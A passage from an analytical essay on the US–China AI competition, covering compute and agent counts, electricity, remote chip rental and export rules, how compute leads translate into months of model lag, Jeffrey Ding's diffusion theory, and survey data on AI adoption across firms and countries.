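| Chips bought or made, in H100-equivalents | 14 million | 2 million |
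| Share installed and running | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those that run agents | 25% | 25% |
| Agents per H100-equivalent | 10 | 10 |
| Agents running at once | 28 million | 4 million |

The 80 per cent figure is realistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install. The 25 per cent and the ten agents per H100-equivalent are assumptions. The ten would hold if one H100-equivalent produced 500 tokens (word fragments) a second and each agent needed 50. The example also assumes that both countries run the same model and use their chips at full capacity.

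With these numbers, the leader has seven times as many agents because it has seven times as many chips. The ratio does not depend on the invented figures as long as they are the same for both countries, but they could differ. If the follower uses half its chips for agents and runs a smaller model that fits 20 agents on each chip, it has 16 million agents, and the leader's advantage shrinks to 1.75 to one. The follower's agents will be less able, and it will have fewer chips left for research, but that may be a worthwhile trade for routine work.

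Much of the actual American stock of AI chips does work other than frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, to models for biology or robotics, and to systems that choose what people see online. Around the middle of 2025, outside estimates had Meta splitting its chips about equally between frontier AI and these recommendation systems. A country that uses many of its chips for recommendations has a smaller AI workforce than its chip total suggests.

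These other uses weaken the claim about how much AI a country runs now more than the claim about how much it could run. A company can move chips from running recommendations to running agents if agents pay better, and Meta appears to have begun doing so in late 2025. China also uses chips for other purposes, and it has fewer chips to move. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as the median estimate for all of China.

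Parrack also argues that if China put half its compute into research, one American lab could match that amount and leave the United States with 17 times as much as China for running AI. The arithmetic is right, since if China's total compute is 1, the United States has 9 and would have 8.5 left, against China's 0.5. But the calculation subtracts research compute for only one American lab. American companies duplicate one another's work, and if three labs each did the same research, the ratio would be 15.

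If a new method halves the compute that an agent needs, both countries can run twice as many agents, and the ratio between them stays at seven. The extra agents may be worth less, though, once a country has enough for its most valuable work. Compute is already becoming less of a limit for simple questions. In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues cite a test in which models small enough for a laptop or phone correctly answered 88.7 per cent of one-off chat and reasoning questions. A system that sent only the harder questions to a data centre used 62 per cent less compute. A country short of AI chips can meet much of its everyday demand this way.

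Agents need more compute because they work through many steps and keep long records in memory. Demand for them helped to push up the price of renting AI chips by about 30 per cent in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. The price would have fallen if American firms had had more compute than they could use. Chips were therefore scarce even in the country that had most of them, and more chips would have allowed it to run more AI.

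H100-equivalents are also an imperfect guide to how many agents a country can run. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6 times. Running an agent depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data, and the newest systems have improved more at moving data than at arithmetic. This favours the country with the newest chips, though Huawei's best 2026 chip is less far behind in moving data than in arithmetic. It moves data about as fast as an H100 but does half the arithmetic.

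### Electricity

AI chips can't run without electricity, and China is much better than the United States at building power plants. Wang reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. China also has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States has none.

Dunnmon and colleagues calculate a country's AI output as the useful work it gets from each watt, multiplied by either the power it can deliver to AI or the power its chips could draw, whichever is smaller. A country whose chips could draw 20 gigawatts but whose grid can deliver only 15 has to leave a quarter of them idle. If this happened to the leader in the example above, its advantage would drop from seven to about five. More power plants would not help the follower while it had too few chips to use the extra power.

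China is far from running short of electricity for AI. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power needs of those 15 million at just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. At that rate, two million H100-equivalents would need about 1.3 gigawatts. Even if Chinese chips used three times as much power for the same work, they would need about 4 gigawatts, or 0.2 per cent of the generating capacity China has added since 2020. Abundant power lets China run less efficient chips in larger numbers. Heim estimates that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. China could easily supply the electricity for that many chips, but getting them would be hard.

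The United States generates enough electricity for its AI chips too, but has trouble getting it to them. Dunnmon and colleagues describe long waits for grid connections, overloaded local substations and slow permits. Local opposition has led developers to cancel $18 billion worth of data centre projects and delay another $46 billion. Demand for power is also growing fast. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, and the company forecasts low double digits for 2027, which would be about as much power as all the world's AI chips needed at the start of 2026.

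Electricity could therefore stop the American advantage from growing as fast as American chip purchases. It would put China ahead only if the American shortage were severe or the supply of Chinese chips became much better. Wang once thought China was better placed in the long run, because it would have almost every other advantage if it solved its chip problem. Wang has since changed position, partly because the compute gap keeps widening, and now expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to become competitive.

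### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips in another country, such as Malaysia, and use them over the internet. Epoch AI's counts of Chinese compute leave these chips out, and American rules still generally allowed such rentals in April 2026. Chinese companies therefore had access to more compute than the national shares suggest. In the example above, renting another 500,000 H100-equivalents in third countries would cut the leader's advantage from 7 times to 5.6 times.

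A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). If the rule causes the delays that Chinese labs expect, this would confirm that the labs relied a good deal on rented chips, at least for developing models.

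How much compute the rule removes will depend on how many licences Washington grants and on whether data centres can identify their customers. Smugglers have used front companies to hide the final buyer of a chip, and customers renting compute can do the same. The rule may also make smuggling more attractive, as earlier controls did. The United States permanently loses control of a smuggled chip, but the owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer's access. Compute rented from abroad is therefore less secure for a country than equivalent compute at home.

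### Why seven times the compute gives only months of lead

If the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, progress in algorithms may help explain why its lead in model quality is only six to nine months. Better training methods and data let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI.

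The following illustration combines the two rates. Call compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency "effective compute", and assume that a model's ability depends on it. The leader's effective compute grows by 2.5 × 6 = 15 times a year. A follower with the same algorithms and a seventh of the chips is where the leader was t years ago, where

15^t = 7, so t = ln 7 / ln 15 ≈ 0.72 years, or about 8.6 months.

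A large advantage in chips is worth little time because everything is growing so fast. The leader itself had only a seventh of its present effective compute less than nine months ago. Without any progress in algorithms, the same advantage would be worth more than two years:

| Compute advantage | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 2.5 times | 6 times | 8.6 |
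| 7 times | 3.3 times | 6 times | 7.8 |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 6 times | 10.2 |
| 7 times | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 15 |
| 7 times | 2.5 times | None | 25 |

The growth rate of 3.3 times a year is for the world's total AI computing capacity since 2022 and comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The low figure for algorithms comes from an experiment by Patel and Han (2026) in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

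That is far below sixfold, perhaps because the models were so small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. The calculation may therefore also understate the lag, since a follower with fewer chips gets less out of the same method. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* converts a tenfold advantage into one to two years. The formula gives the same range if effective compute grows about three to ten times a year.

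Because so many different inputs are defensible, the match between 8.6 months and the measured lag is weak evidence that the model is right. It shows only that a large compute lead is compatible with a short model lead. The calculation also uses national totals, although no country trains its best model on all its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses this point to explain why five times the compute might give a lead of only three to six months. Many companies share the chips in both countries, and a model's quality depends on how much compute a single project can use. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which gives a lag of 5.6 months under the formula. China could shorten the lag without more chips by concentrating more of its compute in one lab, leaving less for the others.

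The most important assumption is that the follower has the same algorithms as the leader. If its methods are also three months behind, the lag grows by about two months. The assumption matters even more if Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is right that progress in algorithms has contributed more than compute to the recent growth in ability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work.

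Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation for this, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With equal labour, a country with seven times the compute does research about 2.4 times as fast (7^0.45). If the leader could keep all its discoveries to itself, its algorithms would improve sixfold in a year and the follower's only about twofold. The lag would grow from 8.6 months to about 13 in the first year and keep growing. China's actual lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and did not grow in this way. China may have made up for some of its missing chips with more researchers, but the main reason is more likely that methods spread through publication, hiring and distillation. A compute lead lets a country run more AI whether or not its rivals learn its methods,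 but it lengthens the lead in model quality only to the extent that rivals fail to learn them.

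## Why wide use has mattered more than invention

A country can own most of the world's AI chips and still gain little from them if its firms don't change how they work. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) makes the fullest case that wide use of new technology decided earlier contests between leading economies. Ding compared the main rivals in three industrial revolutions. Each time, several countries were close to the frontier of invention, and the one that pulled ahead had spread a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy.

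### Two theories of how technology makes a country powerful

Ding wrote the book to challenge an older account, leading-sector theory. It holds that a breakthrough creates a new, fast-growing industry, and the country that dominates the industry collects monopoly profits until others learn to compete. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding gives the usual examples: British cotton textiles, German chemicals, and Japanese cars and consumer electronics. Historians such as Paul Kennedy popularized the theory, according to an IMF book review (2024). The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, described the historical route to dominance as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

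| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Industries that matter | A few new, fast-growing ones | Nearly all, through a technology they share |
| When the gains come | Early, while the pioneer has little competition | Decades later, once many industries have adapted |
| Source of the advantage | Monopoly profits in the new industries | Higher productivity across the economy |
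| Institutions that help | Top research centres, elite experts, protection against leaks | Training for large numbers of ordinary engineers, and links between researchers and users |

A list of technologies is not enough to tell the theories apart. For the first industrial revolution, Ding's doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), lists iron and steam as both candidate leading sectors and candidate general-purpose technologies. In a review of Ding's book, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), Drezner, Wei and colleagues include electricity, the textbook general-purpose technology, among the leading sectors that earlier scholars studied. The theories differ on whether a technology made a country richer through the profits of one industry or through changes in how all the others worked, and settling that takes much more judgement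 than dating an invention.

### Ding's argument

Ding starts from economic growth. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding calls economic power the most "fungible" kind, because a rich country can turn wealth into armed force or reputation. Some sources of growth run out. China has drawn on a large young workforce and on migration from farms to cities, and both are fading. Over several decades, a country can keep growing faster than its rivals only if its productivity also grows faster.

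The next premise is that one industry, however innovative, is too small to do this. If an industry makes up 8 per cent of the economy and doubles its productivity, national output rises by about 8 per cent. A technology that raises productivity by only 15 per cent, but does so in industries that make up 80 per cent of the economy, raises national output by 12 per cent.

Those broad gains come late. A general-purpose technology has little effect until each industry has developed equipment, methods and skills to go with it, which Ding says has often taken four or five decades. Rivals can learn the invention itself in that time, so being first gives little advantage when the large gains arrive, and the country that adapts fastest gets most of the benefit.

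Finally, Ding argues that the speed of adaptation depends on "skill infrastructure", the schools, universities and technical associations that train many people to apply the technology. Few of these people are inventors. For AI, they would be engineers who fit an existing model to the needs of a hospital or a parts supplier, perhaps by training it further on specialised data. *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (Kuo, 2025) gives Ding's shortest version of the theory, that leadership depends on the channels between a country's Silicon Valleys and its Iowa Cities.

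The last premise is the most open to doubt. Ding accepts that vested interests and willingness to reorganise also affect how fast a technology spreads, but focuses on skills partly because the other factors are hard to measure and vary between industries. This is a sensible study design, but it does not show that skills matter most.

The theory also covers only part of national power. Ding (2023) testified to the US Senate that it had less bearing on how AI could affect national security other than through economic growth.

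### Three industrial revolutions

Ding attributes Britain's lead over France and the Netherlands in the first industrial revolution to the slower spread of iron machinery and mechanisation through the whole economy, rather than to cotton, its spectacular new industry. Economic historians' evidence on timing supports this. Cotton boomed from the 1780s, but Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after James Watt's engine. Ding argues that Britain's advantage was a high average level of technical knowledge among the mechanics and machinists who installed and adapted the machines. Mechanics' institutes offered them evening lectures. Cotton still deserves some of the credit, because the mills bought many of the early machines, which gave machine makers practice.

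In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, the United States overtook Britain in efficiency as well as size. Germany had the stronger chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but it did not become the productivity leader. American factories had adopted interchangeable manufacture, in which machine tools cut metal parts so precisely that any part fitted any copy of the product, and workers no longer had to file each piece by hand. Makers of sewing machines and bicycles needed many of the same cutting operations, so a better tool for one industry soon helped another. Universities founded with federal land grants taught practical mechanical engineering across the country, not only at elite institutions. Drezner and colleagues recount that even in chemistry, where German scientists made more of the discoveries, the United States gained by applying basic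 processes in many industries.

There are other explanations for the American rise. The United States had a huge home market, cheap raw materials and expensive labour, all of which gave manufacturers reasons to mechanise. A comparison of two or three countries cannot separate the effects of these conditions from the effect of engineering schools.

Japan is the most useful case, because leading-sector theory predicts a change of leader that never happened. By the 1980s Japanese firms had won large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. In a poll late in that decade, more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat. Japan's total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, reached about 90 per cent of the American level and then stalled in the 1990s. Ding points out that Japan was slower to adopt computers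 across its economy, and blames a shortage of software engineers. Japan had some excellent university centres but few places that trained ordinary programmers. American universities were free to develop computer science as a new discipline, and the United States attracted many foreign students and engineers.

David Kang, one of the reviewers in the collection by Drezner and colleagues, objects that Japan had too few people to match the United States, whatever it did with computers. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 per cent of the American figure and its total output at 71 per cent. These numbers cannot both use the same prices. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85 per cent of American output per person its economy would have been about 43 per cent as large. The 71 per cent must owe a lot to the yen's high exchange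 rate. So Kang is right that Japan was very unlikely to become the larger economy. But population does not explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up, which is what Ding's theory addresses. Japan's financial crash at the start of the 1990s might explain some of it, and Ding agrees that fiscal and monetary policy played a part.

### How much the cases can prove

Three cases are few, so Ding also ran a statistical test on a much larger group of countries and found that those with better training in software engineering made more use of computers. This supports the link between skills and diffusion for one technology, but the cause could run the other way, since firms that use many computers create a demand for courses. The test also doesn't cover the next link, from wide use to a change in the ranking of great powers, because such changes are too rare to test statistically.

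A bigger problem for the comparison with AI is that the winners also invented a great deal. Britain had Watt's engine and much of the early textile machinery, and the United States had the transistor and the microprocessor. Germany and Japan are good evidence that leading in important new industries is not enough, but no country in these cases won while inventing little. The United States before 1914 came closest, because it relied heavily on European science, but even then Thomas Edison was building power stations there. So the history is better evidence that invention is insufficient than that it is unnecessary. Working at the frontier may also help diffusion, for example when engineers leave a leading lab to found companies that serve other industries.

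Two of Ding's reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also want to know in advance which kinds of training work, instead of learning it from the results. Ding concedes that the book does not specify this. The form of training changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees, and only its function, to broaden engineering knowledge, stayed the same. That makes the theory hard to refute, because one can nearly always find some form of training in a country where a technology spread well.

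Drezner similarly complains that scholars tend to recognise technologies as general-purpose only in hindsight. Ding answers that researchers can already measure how general-purpose a technology is, for instance by counting how many classes of patent use its vocabulary. The complaint is now much weaker for AI, because people already use the same models in many kinds of work.

### China's diffusion deficit

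Ding applied the theory to China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024). Most assessments of a country's scientific strength count research spending, publications and patents. Ding gives more weight to how widely a country can put new technology to use, and finds China much weaker at this than at producing innovations.

The Soviet Union trained huge numbers of scientists, spent heavily on research and launched Sputnik, but its planned economy was bad at moving new methods from the laboratory into ordinary factories. The CIA had noticed this problem by 1969. The United States before 1914, by contrast, was better at using technology than at scientific discovery.

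For China, Ding divided the indicators of the Global Innovation Index, an international ranking, into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China's average rank was about 14th for innovation and about 47th for diffusion. Chinese businesses also lagged in adopting cloud computing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) reports that in 2020 and 2021 China had 29 universities that could train average AI engineers, while the United States had 159, more than 20 times as many relative to population. Weak exchange between Chinese universities and industry also hindered diffusion.

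Some of these indicators have aged better than others. A university counted if it employed at least one researcher with at least one paper at a leading AI conference. Chinese researchers now publish far more at such conferences, so more Chinese universities almost certainly qualify. The measure was odd from the start, because a technical college that trains thousands of competent programmers but publishes nothing would not count, even though Ding's theory favours just that kind of institution. Cloud computing remains a relevant indicator because many firms use AI through it, but a Chinese manufacturer can also run an open-weight model on its own servers.

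Kang finds evidence in Ding's own book against the claim that China is bad at absorbing technology. The book attributes 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to rising total factor productivity, which a country with that weakness could hardly have achieved. But part of the rise came from market reforms and from workers leaving low-productivity farms, and copying factory methods from abroad is easier than reorganising a modern economy around something new.

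Ding still thought the United States was better placed to spread AI, in both an interview with The Wire China and his reply to the reviewers. In the reply, he criticises American policymakers for focusing on stopping innovations from leaking to China, and warns them against shutting out Chinese students who would add to the supply of AI engineers. The deficit was a fair reading of the data from around 2020, but figures on how many firms use AI are better evidence for the present than rankings of universities and cloud services.

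### Why earlier technologies took decades

The economist Paul David explained the delay for electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Machines had to stand close to the shaft, those that needed the most power went nearest the engine, and the whole system turned even when only a few machines had work. At first, many owners who bought electric motors just replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

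The large gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor. A factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and move into a cheaper single-storey building, because it no longer had to stack its floors around a drive shaft. These changes required new buildings, cheap power from central stations and engineers who knew how to design such a plant, so owners whose old factories were still sound had good reason to wait. Edison opened the first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. David linked roughly half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors.

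Old habits can also delay a technology that is ready to use. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, cites the historian Elting Morison on the move from iron to steel. Morison thought everything necessary was in place by 1857, but the change threatened the skills and hierarchy that ironworkers depended on, and it took decades. Ding adds that this resistance was in a single industry, while a general-purpose technology meets it in every industry it enters.

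Statistics can make the delay look longer than it is. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) starts from the fact that firms invest a lot in things that official figures mostly miss, such as new procedures and staff training. In a company of 100 workers, each making one unit of output a year, five might stop production work for three years to redesign the company around a new technology.

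| | Workers in production | Workers redesigning | Measured output | Output including new know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Each of the three years | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 103 | 103 |

Statisticians count the five workers as an input but do not count the know-how they produce. Measured productivity therefore falls by 5 per cent and later jumps by more than 8, although the company has really improved by 3. Plotted over time, measured productivity forms a rough J.

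When Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected for the unmeasured investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, their estimate of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure. They inferred this investment largely from companies' stock market values, so the correction is too big if investors were too optimistic. Mismeasurement also can't explain the whole delay, because most American factories still ran on steam before 1900.

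### Does AI fit the pattern?

Some of the infrastructure that electricity had to wait for is already in place for AI, because offices have the computers and internet connections they need to use a model. Schneider put a version of this objection to Ding, pointing out that the United States now has an integrated national economy and a venture capital industry looking for such opportunities. AI does need data centres and power, but a few companies can build those for millions of users, whereas a bakery that wanted electric motors had to rewire its own building.

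Firms still have to redesign work around AI. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but changes none of its procedures is like a factory owner who bought an electric motor but kept the belts. Unlike the motor, AI can help with the redesign. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's old database, draft the new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. But it cannot decide that a manager's approval is no longer necessary, or accept legal responsibility for a diagnosis. As models improve, waiting for people to do these things is likely to account for more of the remaining delay.

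New firms may avoid much of this reorganisation. In David's account, electric motors spread fastest in industries that were expanding and building new plants. A start-up organised around AI from the start has no old way of working to replace, and it can take customers from firms that do. This is quicker than waiting for every established firm to change, provided that the law and customers allow it, which they often don't in hospitals and schools.

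Politics could slow the adoption of AI even if the technology is ready. Schneider worries that change might come so fast that voters and threatened industries block it. In *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, Schneider and Mittelsteadt cite a poll in which 72 per cent of American voters favoured slowing AI progress, and warn that licensing rules could protect existing firms and raise prices. They also argue that governments can shorten the delay with clearer regulation and more flexible education. If they are right, policy was partly responsible for the delays of four or five decades in earlier cases, which makes those cases a weaker guide to how long AI must take.

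Wei and Solingen ask, more radically, whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that its self-replication becomes the main driver of its spread. Ding's reply to the reviewers doesn't address this question, which threatens the part of his theory about skills. Electric motors needed electricians and computers needed programmers, but if an AI system can do the job of the average AI engineer, a country can make up for a shortage of such engineers with more chips. Compute would then supply some of the skilled labor that Ding expects universities to train, much as in Heim's argument about virtual employees.

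For the United States and China, this would change the explanation for the American advantage more than the advantage itself. By Ding's figures, the United States had far more universities able to train AI engineers than China, and it also has about seven times the compute. But the policy consequences are very different. If diffusion depends on people, export controls do little to hold China back, and visas for foreign students matter a lot. If it depends on chips, export controls also limit how fast Chinese firms can adopt AI.

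In his book, Ding expects no large productivity payoff from AI before 2030. Modern AI took off around 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. Ding's claim is cautious, since a delay of four or five decades, as in the historical cases, would put the payoff in the 2050s or early 2060s.

By the autumn of 2026 the best models could finish software jobs that take a person a working day or more, and they were improving at a rate the electric motor never matched. Long delays like those of the past are now less likely, because models can write many of the complementary tools that users once had to wait for. But Ding's forecast concerns output across the economy, and models can improve enormously while firms change very little.

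By a rough calculation, for Ding to be wrong, American labour productivity growth would have to speed up as much as it did during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s, by about 1.5 percentage points a year. If that began at the start of 2027, it would add about 4.5 per cent to output by the end of 2029. AI would by then have to make people 20 per cent more productive in nearly a quarter of all work, by value. Electricity never spread nearly that fast. It is possible for software delivered over the internet, though most firms would have to start redesigning their work almost at once.

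If they did, the J-curve implies that official productivity figures might fall at first. Weak figures in 2028 could mean either that Ding is right about the delay or that firms are making the investments that will end it. The amount of staff time companies spend on reorganising would be a better early sign.

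## Who is using AI now, and for what

Developing a frontier model takes rare skills and a great many chips, while deploying one takes an internet connection and useful tasks for it to do. Patterson calls deployment "fairly independent" of development, because a country with little AI research can still put AI to use quickly if it has electricity, good data, competitive firms and interested households. The gap between the two is hard to measure because people use "adoption" to mean several things.

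### Four meanings of adoption

"Adoption" can mean that a person has tried AI once, that a person uses it every week, that a firm pays for it, or that a firm has built it into the way it works. A firm may pay for AI that its staff seldom open. An insurer that has built AI into its work might have an AI system settle small claims, so that employees see only the disputed ones. Only this last kind of adoption resembles the factory that gave every machine its own motor.

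Many American workers use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, but far fewer use it daily. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives November 2025 results from the Real-Time Population Survey, a survey of individuals. It reports that 40.7 per cent of workers used generative AI in their jobs, 35.2 per cent had done so in the past week, and 12 per cent had used it daily that week.

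Among firms, too, far fewer use AI heavily than use it at all. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, which Patterson cites, 71 per cent used AI at least occasionally, but only 7 per cent used it significantly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week.

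### How many American firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 replies from the winter of 2025–26. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put AI questions to senior executives at about the same time, in its Survey of Business Uncertainty. The answers are very far apart:

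| Survey | Who answers | What the figure means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms | Share of firms that use AI in a business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employees | Firms | Share of employees who work at such firms | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Share of workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Share of the workforce at firms that use AI | 78% |

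Allen thinks that firm size explains much of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent. About 57 per cent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the largest firms employ most of the workforce and use AI the most. But size seems to be the smaller part of the explanation, because the Census Bureau's own employee-weighted figure is only 14 points higher, which leaves 46 points unexplained. Allen's other suggestions must therefore matter more than he allows. Executives may count trivial uses that a Census respondent would not mention, and they may feel pressure to look up to date. The Census survey also has a weakness, because only about a tenth of the firms surveyed reply.

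The Census figures are still the best guide to the trend, because the bureau repeats the survey every two weeks. The share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025, as Tabarrok recounts in *AI and Employment* (2026). It then jumped to about 18 per cent, but only because the bureau stopped asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

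Firms have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a government working paper that compared firms' plans with what they did. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI by the following spring, and just over 21 per cent were.

Most of this use is office work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 52 per cent of firms that use AI use it in sales and marketing, 45 per cent in strategy and business development, and 41 per cent in IT. Use is least common in production, distribution and sourcing. More than half of the firms use AI in three functions or fewer. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85 per cent report its use for writing or editing, and about half for searching for information.

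Software is the exception, because programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents. Agents were involved in 83,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

### Countries without frontier labs

Microsoft also publishes the broadest comparison of countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at all during the period, so even light use counts. The estimate starts from anonymous data on more than a billion Windows devices (Campus Technology, *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*, 2026). Microsoft then adjusts for phones and for people without a device (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025).

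| Economy | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% | 1 |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% | 2 |
| France | 40.9% | 47.8% | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 42.2% | 8 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 16 |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 21 |
| Germany | 26.5% | 31.1% | 23 |
| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% | 48 |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% | 67 (joint) |

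None of the 20 economies that rank above the United States in AI adoption owns a frontier lab, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The top of the ranking changed little in the second quarter of 2026. Adoption in the UAE rose to 73.3 per cent, according to a September 2026 story from the Thai news service RYT9. The United States reached 33.0 per cent and stayed in 21st place, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

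Microsoft's exact country ranks are doubtful. In the Real-Time Population Survey, about half of Americans said in November 2025 that they used generative AI outside work, while Microsoft's figure for that half-year was 28 per cent. Denmark's rank looks even odder. Microsoft puts it just below the United States and about level with Italy, but when Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked people directly in 2025, about 48 per cent of Danes had used generative AI, compared with only 20 per cent of Italians. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) also found that most Danish employers in the occupations most exposed to AI had introduced chatbot initiatives.

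A different kind of data also supports Singapore's high rank. Anthropic's Economic Index compares each country's share of the use of its Claude models with its share of the world's working-age people. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, and the United States 3.6 times. The index covers only Anthropic's customers and leaves out China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* points out that use in the index rises with national income, and Misra and colleagues found the same pattern in Microsoft's data. Income does not explain everything, because the United States is richer than most of the countries ranked above it. Patterson credits the UAE and Singapore with investing heavily in fast internet and in digital training for students and workers.

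AI use in the UAE is high but may be quite shallow. The typical UAE business that paid for an AI tool spent 268 dirhams a month on it in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The UAE’s AI Adoption Is a World Record* (2026), a press release carried by IT Business Net. That is about $73, enough for three or four ordinary chatbot subscriptions.

A better model can raise adoption far from the lab that made it. Microsoft reports that use of ChatGPT surged in South Korea after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models. The share of Koreans using AI grew by 43 per cent between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The share in Japan grew by 34 per cent as models got better at Japanese. Both grew faster than the share in the United States, where OpenAI is based.

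### How China pursues deployment

Microsoft's figure for China looks implausibly low. It gives the country the same rate of use as Guatemala and Peru, and implies about 160 million users. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has more than 100 million users a day, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. The official China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. That is more than three times the number implied by Microsoft's estimate for the same half-year. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft warns of limited coverage in parts of China.

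The official figure is probably more accurate, although such surveys also count people who rarely use AI. By these figures, a smaller share of people use AI in China than in the United States, but China has several times as many users.

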